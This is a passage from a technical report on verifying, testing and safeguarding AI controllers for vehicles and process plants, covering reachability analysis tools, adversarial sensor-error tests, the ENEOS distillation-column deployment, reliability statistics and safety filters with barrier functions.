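The second case study is a simulated rover that must avoid obstacles, inspired by a NASA concept for driving on the Moon at night. The rover estimates its position from camera images. Without headlights, the error bound grows by 10 cm per second in each direction and by about one degree per second in heading, much as a drifting sensor's error grows between calibrations. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

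Lin and colleagues tested a model predictive controller with its commands stored on a grid and a neural network they had trained to imitate it. The unsafe set was larger for the neural network, partly because it imitated the original controller imperfectly and partly because the calculated bounds on its commands were loose.

They also compared the proof with random testing of the model predictive controller. From each state on the grid, they simulated 10,000 runs with random errors within the bounds and recorded the smallest margin. These runs missed many states that RoVer-CoRe identified as unsafe. For this controller, the program could find the worst errors by checking all the stored commands, and it produced specific sequences of errors that led to collisions, so the additional unsafe states were not just a result of loose bounds.

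More random runs would probably not have helped much, since the results stabilized within the first tenth of the samples. As with the fuel-injection sensor, random errors seldom combine in the worst way, and a collision may require errors that keep pushing the rover in the same direction. A tester who saw the results stabilize after 1,000 runs could easily have taken this as evidence that the remaining states were safe.

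The researchers also used the analysis to decide when to switch on the headlights. For each state, they calculated how long the rover could drive in the dark before a collision might become unavoidable even with perfect estimates. The rover had to switch the lights on slightly earlier with the neural network than with the original controller.

### How loose bounds grow

Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, an established tool for verifying systems with neural networks. Both tools analyzed the same rover, with one round obstacle, a fixed error bound and a controller with two layers of 128 neurons. NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's for a 0.5-second run and 3.2 times as large for a 2.5-second run.

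Both results are sound, but the larger set contains states that NNV cannot prove safe and RoVer-CoRe can. NNV represents all the reachable states at a given time as a geometric shape, and in this test the researchers enclosed that shape in a box after every step. Each box includes some states that the system cannot reach, and the calculation for the next step starts from those states too. The tank calculation with independent ranges failed in much the same way.

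Without the box after every step, NNV's set for a one-second run was 2.0 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's, compared with 2.4 times with the box. However, the number of shapes then grew exponentially, and the calculation became impractical for runs longer than about a second. The main comparison took NNV about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores and RoVer-CoRe about 27 seconds on a graphics card. RoVer-CoRe's developers designed this test, and one small system is not enough to rank the two tools in general.

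Both case studies use simulated vehicles with three state variables, not industrial plants. RoVer-CoRe is still the closest match to the problem of wrong sensor readings, because it models errors that enter between the true state and the controller.

### Training and repairing controllers so that a proof succeeds

An engineer can also design the controller so that a proof is possible. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train two neural networks together, one as the controller and one as its certificate. The training program searches for states and disturbances that violate the certificate's conditions, then adjusts both networks to remove the violations. When it finds no more, it repeats the search over a larger region. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN then checks the result.

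The certificate, called a storage function, generalizes a Lyapunov function:

V(x') − V(x) ≤ γ²d² − z²

where d is the disturbance and z the resulting deviation. Added up over a whole run, this limits the total squared deviation to γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus the starting value of V. A separate condition requires the region V(x) ≤ ρ to be invariant.

Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a motor at its pivot. A disturbance of up to a tenth of the maximum torque acted on the motor. The table compares the sizes of the regions they could certify, measured by the range of angles and speeds each region covers.

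| Method | Size of certified region | Relative to older method | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, which replaces nonlinear parts with simple bounds | 0.16 | 1 | 2 seconds |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, same controller and certificate | 8.2 | 51 | 9 minutes |
| Certificate trained, controller unchanged | 10.8 | 68 | 36 minutes |
| Certificate and controller trained together | 12.5 | 78 | 32 minutes |

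Most of the improvement came from the verifier, before any training. The original controller was already much safer than the older method could prove. In a second test, where the motor's response could differ from the command by up to 25%, the certified region was about ten times as large as with the older method.

The performance guarantee was weak, so the invariant region is the more useful result. With γ = 100, the guarantee would still hold if a constant disturbance at the limit of 0.075 newton-metres caused a typical deviation of 7.5 (radians and radians per second combined). The disturbance acted on the motor, not the sensor, so the test does not show how well the method handles false readings.

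Kresse and colleagues start from a finished controller that has failed verification. Their method works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and give one fixed command in each. When forward analysis finds a possible violation, the program searches backward step by step for a point where a different command would have avoided it. It then changes the command only in the affected cells.

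Kresse and colleagues ran one of their controllers, for a simulated car, 1,000 times at random and saw no unsafe behavior, but forward analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and produced a controller that passed the analysis. The researchers could not tell whether the original controller was unsafe in rare cases or whether the analysis had failed it because the bounds were too loose, but the repair is worthwhile either way for an engineer who needs a proof.

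In a cruise-control test, the method repaired all five controllers. The analysis continued until the set of reachable states at one step contained the whole set at the next, which proves safety for unlimited time. For comparison, the researchers gave the original controllers 200,000 more steps of ordinary training aimed at the same safety requirement, but none became safe in every test run. The repair method assumes the controller knows the true state, so these proofs do not cover sensor errors.

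### Combining forward and backward analysis

Loose bounds accumulate from the start of the run in forward analysis and from its end in backward analysis. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens both analyses by having them meet partway through the run. For a simulated car over 50 steps, the FaBRIC method calculates forward for 47 steps and backward for three. If none of the states the car can reach after 47 steps could lead to an unsafe state within three more, the car avoids the unsafe state at the end of the run. The forward analysis covers the earlier steps.

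The backward part needs a different kind of set for each type of requirement. To prove that a system avoids an unsafe state, the program must find every state that might lead there under some disturbance, so its estimate must not be too small. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the program must count only states that lead there under every disturbance, so its estimate must not be too large.

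Whether FaBRIC saved time depended on the problem. On the car, which has four state variables, FaBRIC was two to three times as fast as forward analysis alone at proving both requirements. On an easier system with four variables, forward analysis took two to three seconds and FaBRIC took several times as long. On a rotating aircraft model with six variables, FaBRIC was up to 1.7 times as fast as forward analysis at proving the avoidance requirement, but took up to twice as long to prove both requirements.

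The improvement in the backward sets alone was larger. The new algorithm's estimate of the states that might lead to an unsafe state was more than 40 times smaller than the previous best tool's for the car, and more than 2,900 times smaller for the aircraft. As in the repair method, the controller receives the exact state.

### The ARCH-COMP results of 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools for verifying control systems, and one of its categories covers loops with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) presents the results. The comparison applied four tools to 12 systems, all vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, robots, pendulums or similar mechanical systems. The table shows how long three of the tools took to complete a proof for some of these systems.

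| System | State variables | Length of run | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | No result | 67 s | 825 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Four-rotor drone | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | No result |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
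| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Pendulum on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 227 s, for a smaller starting set | No result | Not reported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No result | Not reported | No result |

The number of state variables does not by itself determine how hard a system is to verify. CORA verified the drone, which has 12 variables, in 33 seconds, although six of them started at exactly zero. The docking problem has only four variables, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft, and no tool solved the full problem. The set of states CORA calculated grew without limit, even though the simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach succeeded only when the spacecraft's starting speeds were limited to half the required range.

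The way a controller is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. The two robot controllers had networks with the same structure, but the second was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single states, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster. The tools can also find faults. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a run in which an airplane controller broke its requirement.

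Progress since 2025 has been modest. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools verified and falsified essentially the same cases as the year before, although JuliaReach became much faster on several of them. None of the networks had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, while verifiers can analyze far larger networks in isolation. The controllers received the true state in every problem, so even solving all of the problems would not have shown whether the controllers stay safe when sensor readings are wrong.

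### From small vehicles to a process plant

None of the systems in these studies is a reactor, a tank, a power converter or a grid. Some features of process plants, such as the infrequent control steps in slow plants, would make a proof easier, because bounds loosen more with the number of steps than with elapsed time. The pendulum on a cart was hard partly because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds. In a slow plant with one step a minute, 500 steps would cover more than eight hours.

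A plant may run for months, so a proof that covers a fixed number of steps is rarely enough. The engineer needs an invariant set, or a fallback that takes over before those steps run out.

The number of state variables is a greater obstacle. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables, 100 million for four and a trillion for six. This growth rules out the method behind RoVer-CoRe for most whole plants. Tools that use geometric shapes can handle more variables but are less precise. The laboratory system with four connected tanks is about as large as the smaller ARCH-COMP problems. The simulated Tennessee Eastman plant is much larger, with 53 signals, and the sodium test loop has 143.

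A simple process can have more state variables than it seems to. If the tank's readings arrived one minute late, the next level would depend on both the current and the previous level, so the state would have two variables instead of one. The integral term of a PID controller adds another, as does each internal memory value in a neural network. An engineer can keep the problem small by verifying one loop at a time, but then has to treat the rest of the plant as a disturbance and justify a bound on it.

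An engineer can treat some of the mismatch between the model and the plant as a disturbance. If the inflow to the example tank can be up to 10% above or below its modelled value, the level can change by a further 1 cm each minute. The controller removes a fifth of any deviation per minute, so the invariant range widens by 5 cm on each side, to 0.85–1.15 m. With the same sensor error bound of 0.1 m, the tank would overflow only if the inflow were more than 80% above normal.

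Other differences invalidate the proof. For example, a stuck valve can make the tank overflow even if the sensor is perfectly accurate. Small timing differences can matter too. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the updates as continuous, and the same controller failed the requirement.

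In Xu and Tran's pendulum experiment, a mathematically correct proof based on the frictionless model could still have been unreliable for the real apparatus. To choose a disturbance bound that covers the gap between a model and the real process, engineers have to measure how large that gap is, including in the conditions where the controller is most likely to fail.

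## Testing in simulation and in the plant

Engineers test to find out how well a model matches the plant. Tests can also catch faults that no model includes, such as a swapped signal or a lost data link. But no set of tests covers every case, so the value of a good result depends on how engineers chose the cases and how long they ran the tests.

### From the simulator to direct control

Plants usually introduce an AI controller in stages. In the simulation stage, both the controller and the process are software. Engineers can simulate months of operation in hours and try faults that would be dangerous on real equipment, such as a level sensor that freezes while a tank is filling. This stage shows whether the controller has learned its task and how it handles the faults the engineers thought to include. It cannot expose errors in the simulator, such as the missing friction in Xu and Tran's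 simplified pendulum model.

The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers install the controller on the industrial computer that will run it and connect that computer to a simulated process. This can reveal late commands, rounding differences, wrong units and poor handling of missing data. Suppose the software enters a zero whenever a reading is missing, a fault that would not show up in a simulation where every reading arrives. The one-neuron controller would treat the tank as empty and close the outlet valve, and a tank at its target level would overflow after five minutes.

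In the advisory stage, the AI receives live readings and recommends settings, and operators decide whether to use them. Engineers can see how the AI responds to real noise, raw materials and weather, and experienced operators can spot recommendations that make no sense. However, when operators reject doubtful recommendations, they also keep the process out of the states those recommendations would have led to. Problems that build up over many steps may therefore stay hidden until the AI controls the valves itself.

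Direct control shows how the AI copes with seasons, wear and its own earlier commands, but it tests only conditions that occur during the trial. If a level sensor sticks once in ten years on average, a four-year trial has a 67% chance of containing no such fault. Engineers have to cover rare faults in the earlier stages, where they can create them on purpose.

### Random tests and searches for the worst case

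If an engineer tests the example tank with a new random sensor error of up to 10 cm every minute, the level varies around its target with a standard deviation of about 2 cm. It would rise 9 cm above the target less than once in 10,000 years, because that requires a long run of readings that are nearly all far too low. If the sensor always reads 10 cm low, the level reaches 9 cm above the target in 11 minutes.

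A better random test would also draw a constant offset for each run, so about one run in 20 would have an offset near the harmful end of the range. This stops working when there are many sensors. If an accident required eight sensors to have offsets in the worst twentieth of their ranges at once, it would occur in about one random run in 26 billion.

A worst-case search uses the result of each run to choose the next. The program scores a run by how close the process came to an unsafe state, changes the sensor errors within the error bound, and keeps the changes that bring the process closer. If the search finds an accident, the engineer can replay that case and fix the controller. If it finds none, the controller may still be unsafe, because the search can miss the worst case.

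The search complements the proofs in the previous section. It gives a lower bound on the harm that the allowed errors can do, and a reachable set gives an upper bound. The engineer knows the worst case well if the two bounds are close. A large gap means that either the search has missed something or the calculated bounds are too loose. Finding specific errors that lead to an accident shows that the system is unsafe, as it did for Lin and colleagues' rover.

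### Wind turbines with random and adversarial errors

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, April 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated wind farm with two turbines. A turbine leaves slower air behind it, called a wake, which reduces the power of any turbine downwind. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind can steer the wake past the rear one and raise the total power. An AI controller decided every ten seconds how far to turn each turbine, using readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine position and power.

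The researchers trained one controller with random sensor errors, which combined a constant offset for each run with noise in the wind readings. They trained others against a second AI model that learned to choose errors to reduce the farm's power. The random offsets and the chosen errors had the same limits. They then tested the controllers in five standard flow cases and compared the farm's power with what it would produce if the turbines simply faced the wind.

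In its worst case, the controller trained on random errors lost 39% of the power. It also commanded turning angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine. The best controller trained against chosen errors gained 7.9% in its worst case. Even though the random errors included offsets as well as noise, training on them did not prepare the controller for other errors of similar size.

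Training against chosen errors did not always help. A controller trained with another version of this method lost 32% in its worst case. Some controllers became worse at handling accurate readings as they adapted to false ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Quick and colleagues warn that repeating the training from different random starting points would almost certainly give different results.

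The 7.9% is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best controller using the same flow cases they used to report its performance. It is also only the worst result among the errors they tried, so other errors could give a worse one. The allowed errors were large, up to 4 m/s for wind speeds of 6 to 7 m/s, and the simulated air had no turbulence. The study is good evidence that random tests can badly underestimate the possible loss, but it does not show how much a real wind farm would lose.

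### The ENEOS distillation column

The best-documented case of an AI model directly controlling a chemical plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. ENEOS Materials (part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022) uses the column to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID nor more advanced conventional control had managed to automate the task, partly because weather changes upset the column.

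The control company Yokogawa supplied the AI, a reinforcement-learning method that it had developed in 2018 with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Before the project, Yokogawa had tried the method on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulation of an entire plant. Work on the column began in August 2020. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers first built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the AI on it. They then ran the AI on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next they gave it live data and had veteran operators judge its instructions.

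For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. When engineers could not explain the AI's behavior or saw no clear energy benefit, they sent it back for more training. Yokogawa does not list a separate hardware-in-the-loop stage, so this period was probably also the main test of the connection to the real plant.

Direct control began on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The AI kept the level within about 5% of its target, and the staff hope to reach 2%.

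The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year. The outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C during that time, and the AI used about 40% less steam than manual control, according to Yokogawa (2023). ENEOS then adopted the AI for regular use. By September 2026 it had been running for more than four years, apart from regular shutdowns, and the company reported no problems caused by the model.

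All these accounts come from the plant's owner and the vendor, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The steam figure compares the AI with earlier manual operation, and neither company has published the data behind it. The companies also do not report how many sensor faults occurred or how often the fixed limits on the AI's commands took effect. The AI's long use is more convincing than any single figure, because operators could have returned to conventional control at any time.

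ENEOS kept its existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems, and did not use the AI as a safety function. Fixed rules limited the AI's commands, and operators could switch it off. Yoshiro Sakura, who manages production technology at the company, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The four years therefore show that the whole arrangement worked, but they do not show that the AI would have been safe without it.

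### Field tests in buildings

Building control has better data on how often learned controllers are used outside the laboratory, because researchers have counted the studies. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review, cites an earlier survey in which only 11% of the reinforcement-learning studies had reached a real building. In another survey it cites, seven studies, or 14%, reported more than 12 months of continuous operation in a real building, and none reported more than 24. Compared with these studies, the ENEOS column has run for an unusually long time.

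In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found an even smaller share, with 16 papers on reinforcement learning in buildings that included a field test and 638 that did not. They also judged that 71% of the field tests they reviewed, including those of model predictive control, used methods that could give unreliable estimates of performance. They recommend comparing a controller with measured operation of the same building and testing it for at least a week, preferably a month or more. Only 13 of the 104 papers they reviewed reported the costs of running such a system or discussed related difficulties.

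Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) are unusually frank about those difficulties in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*. They tested reinforcement learning and model predictive control for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana, where the controllers adjusted the thermostat setting of a heat pump. Measurement failures and faults in outside data services interrupted the reinforcement learning controller five times, for about seven days in total. Each repair took between half a day and two days of work.

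The failed data links could also have corrupted the AI's training, because this controller kept learning during operation. If a command never reached the thermostat but the software recorded it as carried out, the AI would learn a false relation between its commands and the temperature. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before training on the data. If the controller did not learn during operation, the failure would affect only the lost command.

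Another problem came from using two different sensors, although both worked. The AI used the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump, while the thermostat used its own, coarser sensor and often switched the heating off earlier than the AI predicted. A simulation with a single room temperature would not have shown this conflict.

The trial also exposed an error in the requirements. The occupants reported discomfort three times, and on two of those occasions the controller had met its specification, since the house was at 18°C, the temperature they had asked for at that hour.

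The AI controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant thermostat setting, and the predictive controller used 18.1% less, but the AI also kept the house cooler. Correcting for indoor temperature reduced the savings to 8.0% for the AI and 11.3% for the predictive controller. The difference between the two controllers was not statistically significant before or after the correction. The steam figure from ENEOS may be sound, but without published data nobody outside the project can make a similar correction.

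### How much failure-free running proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and its failures are independent of each other. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is

e^(−λn)

If the failure rate λ is 3/n, the probability of running n hours without a failure is e⁻³, or about 5%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

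| Running time without a failure | 95% upper limit, failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 days |
| 1 year | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 months |
| 4 years | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 months |
| 34 years (300,000 hours) | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 342 years | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |

The 35-day trial at ENEOS could not rule out a failure rate as high as one every 12 days. Four years of continuous running without a failure would lower that limit by a factor of about 40, to nine times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. Lowering it to the SIL 1 maximum would take 34 years without a failure. The true failure rate may be far lower than these limits, but running time alone cannot show that.

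A weak limit on the failure rate can still be useful when a separate safety system backs up the controller. After four years, the limit is 0.75 failures per year. Suppose each failure required a shutdown function that fails once in 200 demands. The limit for both failing together would then be about once in 270 years, provided that nothing disables both at once. Without the shutdown function, the limit would be one accident in 16 months.

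### When the formula does not apply

The calculation assumes that conditions during the test also hold afterwards. A new raw material, a rebuilt pump or a retrained model can break this assumption. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a correction can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. Engineers have to run the corrected version for a long time again to be confident in it.

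Yokogawa reports that a more stable version of the ENEOS model took over in April 2022, so results from the first 840 hours are weak evidence about the new version. Staff were also working on a further version. However, Yokogawa states that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, which is some evidence that it tolerates changes. It is unclear from the published accounts whether any single version has run for the full four years.

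Test results also depend on what counts as a failure. If a fixed limit blocks a dangerous command from the AI, the plant keeps running and nobody outside notices. A record of safe operation is therefore evidence about the AI and its limits together. To assess the AI alone, engineers would have to count every command that the limits blocked and check whether it would have caused harm.

Trouble-free operation is very weak evidence that a system is safe against manipulation. Attacks do not occur at a constant average rate, and four years without trouble may mean only that nobody tried. An attacker can also choose the readings and the moment, as was done with the adversarial errors in the wind-farm study. The relevant evidence is a worst-case search or a proof for a stated number of altered channels.

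### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this reasoning to aircraft. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They concluded that no practical test can demonstrate such reliability. Industrial reliability targets are usually lower, but testing runs into the same problem at SIL 1.

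The number of operating hours collected grows in proportion to the number of copies running, so 34 plants could in principle collect 300,000 hours in a year. Those hours can be combined only if all the plants use the same version under similar conditions, but a model trained for one distillation column would normally need retraining for another.

Fast simulation looks more promising. A controller that makes one decision every 15 minutes makes 1.2 million decisions in 300,000 hours. If the simulator takes a tenth of a second for each, the test takes 33 hours. Butler and Finelli accept that very slow systems can be tested this way, although they expect such systems to need more computing time per decision. Someone must also determine whether each decision was correct.

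Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing the debate 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and the check on the results are trustworthy. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a dangerous condition, running it for more hours does not reduce that chance.

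Another idea is to run several independently written programs and let them vote. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, two should fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing a single very reliable program. AI controllers trained on the same simulator would probably also fail together, because they would share its errors.

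### Adding other evidence

Engineers seldom rely on running time alone. They also know how a system was designed, what they have proved about it and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine such prior beliefs with test results. For an engineer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

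t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 840 hours without a failure, the chance of another 840 hours without one is 50%, and the chance of another year without one is 9%. After four years of continuous running without a failure, the chance of a fifth year without one is 80%.

In a simple version of their model, prior knowledge counts like b extra hours of failure-free running:

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

If the engineer's prior knowledge is equivalent to a million hours of successful testing, another 1,000 hours raises the total by only 0.1%. Nearly all the confidence comes from what the engineer believed beforehand, so those beliefs need strong evidence of their own.

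A good track record provides less assurance than one might expect. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the engineer knows nothing else, the estimated probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successes, this is 5/6. Few AI controllers in chemical plants have a long public record, so there is still little evidence of this kind.

Proofs can add more, but a proof may contain a mistake, and its model may not match the plant. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. The annual verification competition now counts wrong answers, but these are errors in the tools, not mismatches between a model and a real plant.

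### Replies to the argument

Some safety engineers reject failure probabilities for software. They argue that a design fault is either present or absent, and that putting a number on it invites self-deception. They would demand better development and checking methods instead. Others accept the statistics but reach the opposite conclusion to Littlewood and Strigini. They say that because nobody can demonstrate extremely low failure rates, regulators are right to certify software on the basis of good practice.

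Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two groups disagree about which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is itself a question about probabilities. A fault may always be present in the software, but the readings that trigger it arrive unpredictably. They accept part of the first objection, agreeing that good practice and proofs are mainly evidence that a program has no faults, not that it fails at a particular low rate. They suggest separately estimating the probability that a program has no faults, its "probability of perfection".

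The idea suits a small neural network whose safety an engineer has proved under stated assumptions. If the engineer is 95% sure that the proof and its assumptions are right, the remaining 5% is the chance that the network might fail at some unknown rate, and testing can put an upper bound on that rate. However, a learned virtual sensor that is expected to make occasional large errors cannot be perfect in this sense, so engineers need to measure its error rate.

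How low a failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. Littlewood and Strigini reject other writers' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which no claim about software is credible. A safety function that acts only on demand can be much easier to test than a continuous controller. About 300 realistic demands without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a claim that the probability of failure per demand is below 1%, the upper limit for SIL 2. A plant might take decades to have that many real emergencies, but engineers can simulate them on a test rig in days if they know what a realistic emergency looks like.

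## Limiting the AI's commands and falling back to conventional control

No practical test can show that an AI controller is safe on its own, so plants add other safeguards. They can keep its commands within fixed limits, correct any that would lead to an unsafe state, hand control to a simpler controller, or shut the process down with a separate safety system. The software that corrects commands or switches controllers usually relies on the same sensor readings as the AI, so it offers less protection when a reading is wrong.

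### Fixed limits on the output

The simplest protection is to limit the command to an allowed range, often with a maximum rate of change. Suppose the PLC keeps the outlet valve of the example tank at least half open, whatever the AI calculates. The level can then rise by at most 5 cm a minute, so a faulty AI needs at least ten minutes instead of five to raise it from 1.0 m to the rim at 1.5 m.

This delays an overflow but does not prevent it. The only fixed limit that would prevent it is a minimum opening of 1, at which the outflow always matches the inflow. The level could then never rise, so nobody could fill an empty tank.

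*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the layers of limits Google used when it let an AI control the cooling of its data centres. Every five minutes, the AI received data from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked its choice against constraints that the operators had written. The local control system then checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the AI still violated a constraint, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to conventional rules at any time.

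The energy saving, measured against past performance, grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The developers gave up some of the possible saving by deliberately narrowing the AI's range. This is their own account, and it does not report how often the checks blocked an instruction. A second check helps if one list of constraints has a gap or an instruction changes on its way from the cloud. It adds little protection against a false temperature reading if both checks use that reading, and Gamble and Gao do not state whether they did.

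### A filter that predicts the next level

A safety filter changes or blocks an AI command that could lead to an unsafe state. Unlike a fixed limit, it takes the current state into account. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when a command would immediately take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe.

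For the tank, assume an error bound of 0.1 m. The true level may then be 0.1 m above the reading y, and the valve opening u changes it by 0.1(1 − u) over the next minute. The filter allows a command only if

y + 0.1 + 0.1(1 − u) ≤ 1.5

which is the same as u ≥ 10y − 13. At a reading of 1.35 m, the valve must be at least 0.5 open.

| Reading | Highest possible true level | Smallest opening allowed | Command from the one-neuron controller |
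|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 m | 1.40 m | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1.35 m | 1.45 m | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.40 m | 1.50 m | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.45 m | 1.55 m | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.50 m | 1.60 m | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The one-neuron controller always opens the valve at least as far as the filter requires, so the filter never changes its commands. A larger network might open the valve too little. If it commanded 0.2 at a reading of 1.35 m, the true level could reach 1.53 m a minute later. The filter would raise the command to 0.5, which keeps the level at or below 1.5 m.

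When the reading is above 1.5 m, no command satisfies the inequality, because the valve cannot open further than 2. The filter then opens the valve fully. This is safe as long as the error bound holds, because the earlier commands have kept the true level at or below 1.5 m and a fully open valve lowers it by 10 cm a minute.

The filter prevents an overflow but does not restore good control. If the AI kept the valve shut, the filter would hold the reading at 1.4 m, well above the target. Near the limit, the smallest opening the filter allows changes by 0.1 for every centimetre of change in the reading, five times as much as the controller's command does. Sensor noise can therefore make the valve jump back and forth. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, name this chattering as a general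 drawback of safety filters.

### Barrier functions that allow for sensor error

For a process with several state variables, a filter can use a barrier function. Let m(x) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. For the tank, m is 1.5 minus the level. The margin changes at a rate of a(x) + b(x)u, where a(x) is the effect of the process itself and b(x)u the effect of the command. The filter requires

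a(x) + b(x)u + αm(x) ≥ 0

where α is a positive number. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the AI's command.

The condition uses the true state x, but the filter has only an estimate, x̂. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore demand a reserve that depends on the error bound ε:

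a(x̂) + b(x̂)u + αm(x̂) ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|)

L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the most that a, αm and b can change per unit of error in the state. The right-hand side is therefore large enough to cover the most that a wrong estimate can overstate the left-hand side. It grows with the size of the command, because a strong command is risky when its effect is uncertain.

In the tank, a is −0.1 and b is 0.1 at every level, so L₁ and L₃ are zero. With α = 1 per minute and ε = 0.1, the condition becomes

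−0.1 + 0.1u + (1.5 − y) ≥ 0.1

which is the tank filter from before.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. When they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured tilt angle, an ordinary filter let the vehicle leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. The results were the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the vehicle's position and tilt.

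In the camera test, the largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 the filter allowed for. The researchers had also estimated L₁, L₂ and L₃ from a grid of sample states, which can miss the steepest change. The vehicle stayed safe, but the proof did not strictly cover that run.

The required reserve may also be too large for any command to provide. A safe command exists at an estimated state only if ε is smaller than at least one of two quantities:

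|b|/L₃ or (a + αm)/(L₁ + L₂)

For a state in the safe set, the filter has a guaranteed command if the command's effect is clearly larger than the uncertainty about it, or if the process is safe enough without any command. If a state meets neither condition, the filter has no guaranteed command there.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, avoid the need to know ε in advance. Their filter requires

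a(x̂) + b(x̂)u + αm(x̂) ≥ γ₁|b(x̂)| + γ₂b(x̂)²

where the engineer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. They proved that the system stays in the original safe set when errors are small, and in an enlarged set when errors are somewhat larger. The engineer needs an error bound only to calculate which guarantee applies and how large the enlarged set is.

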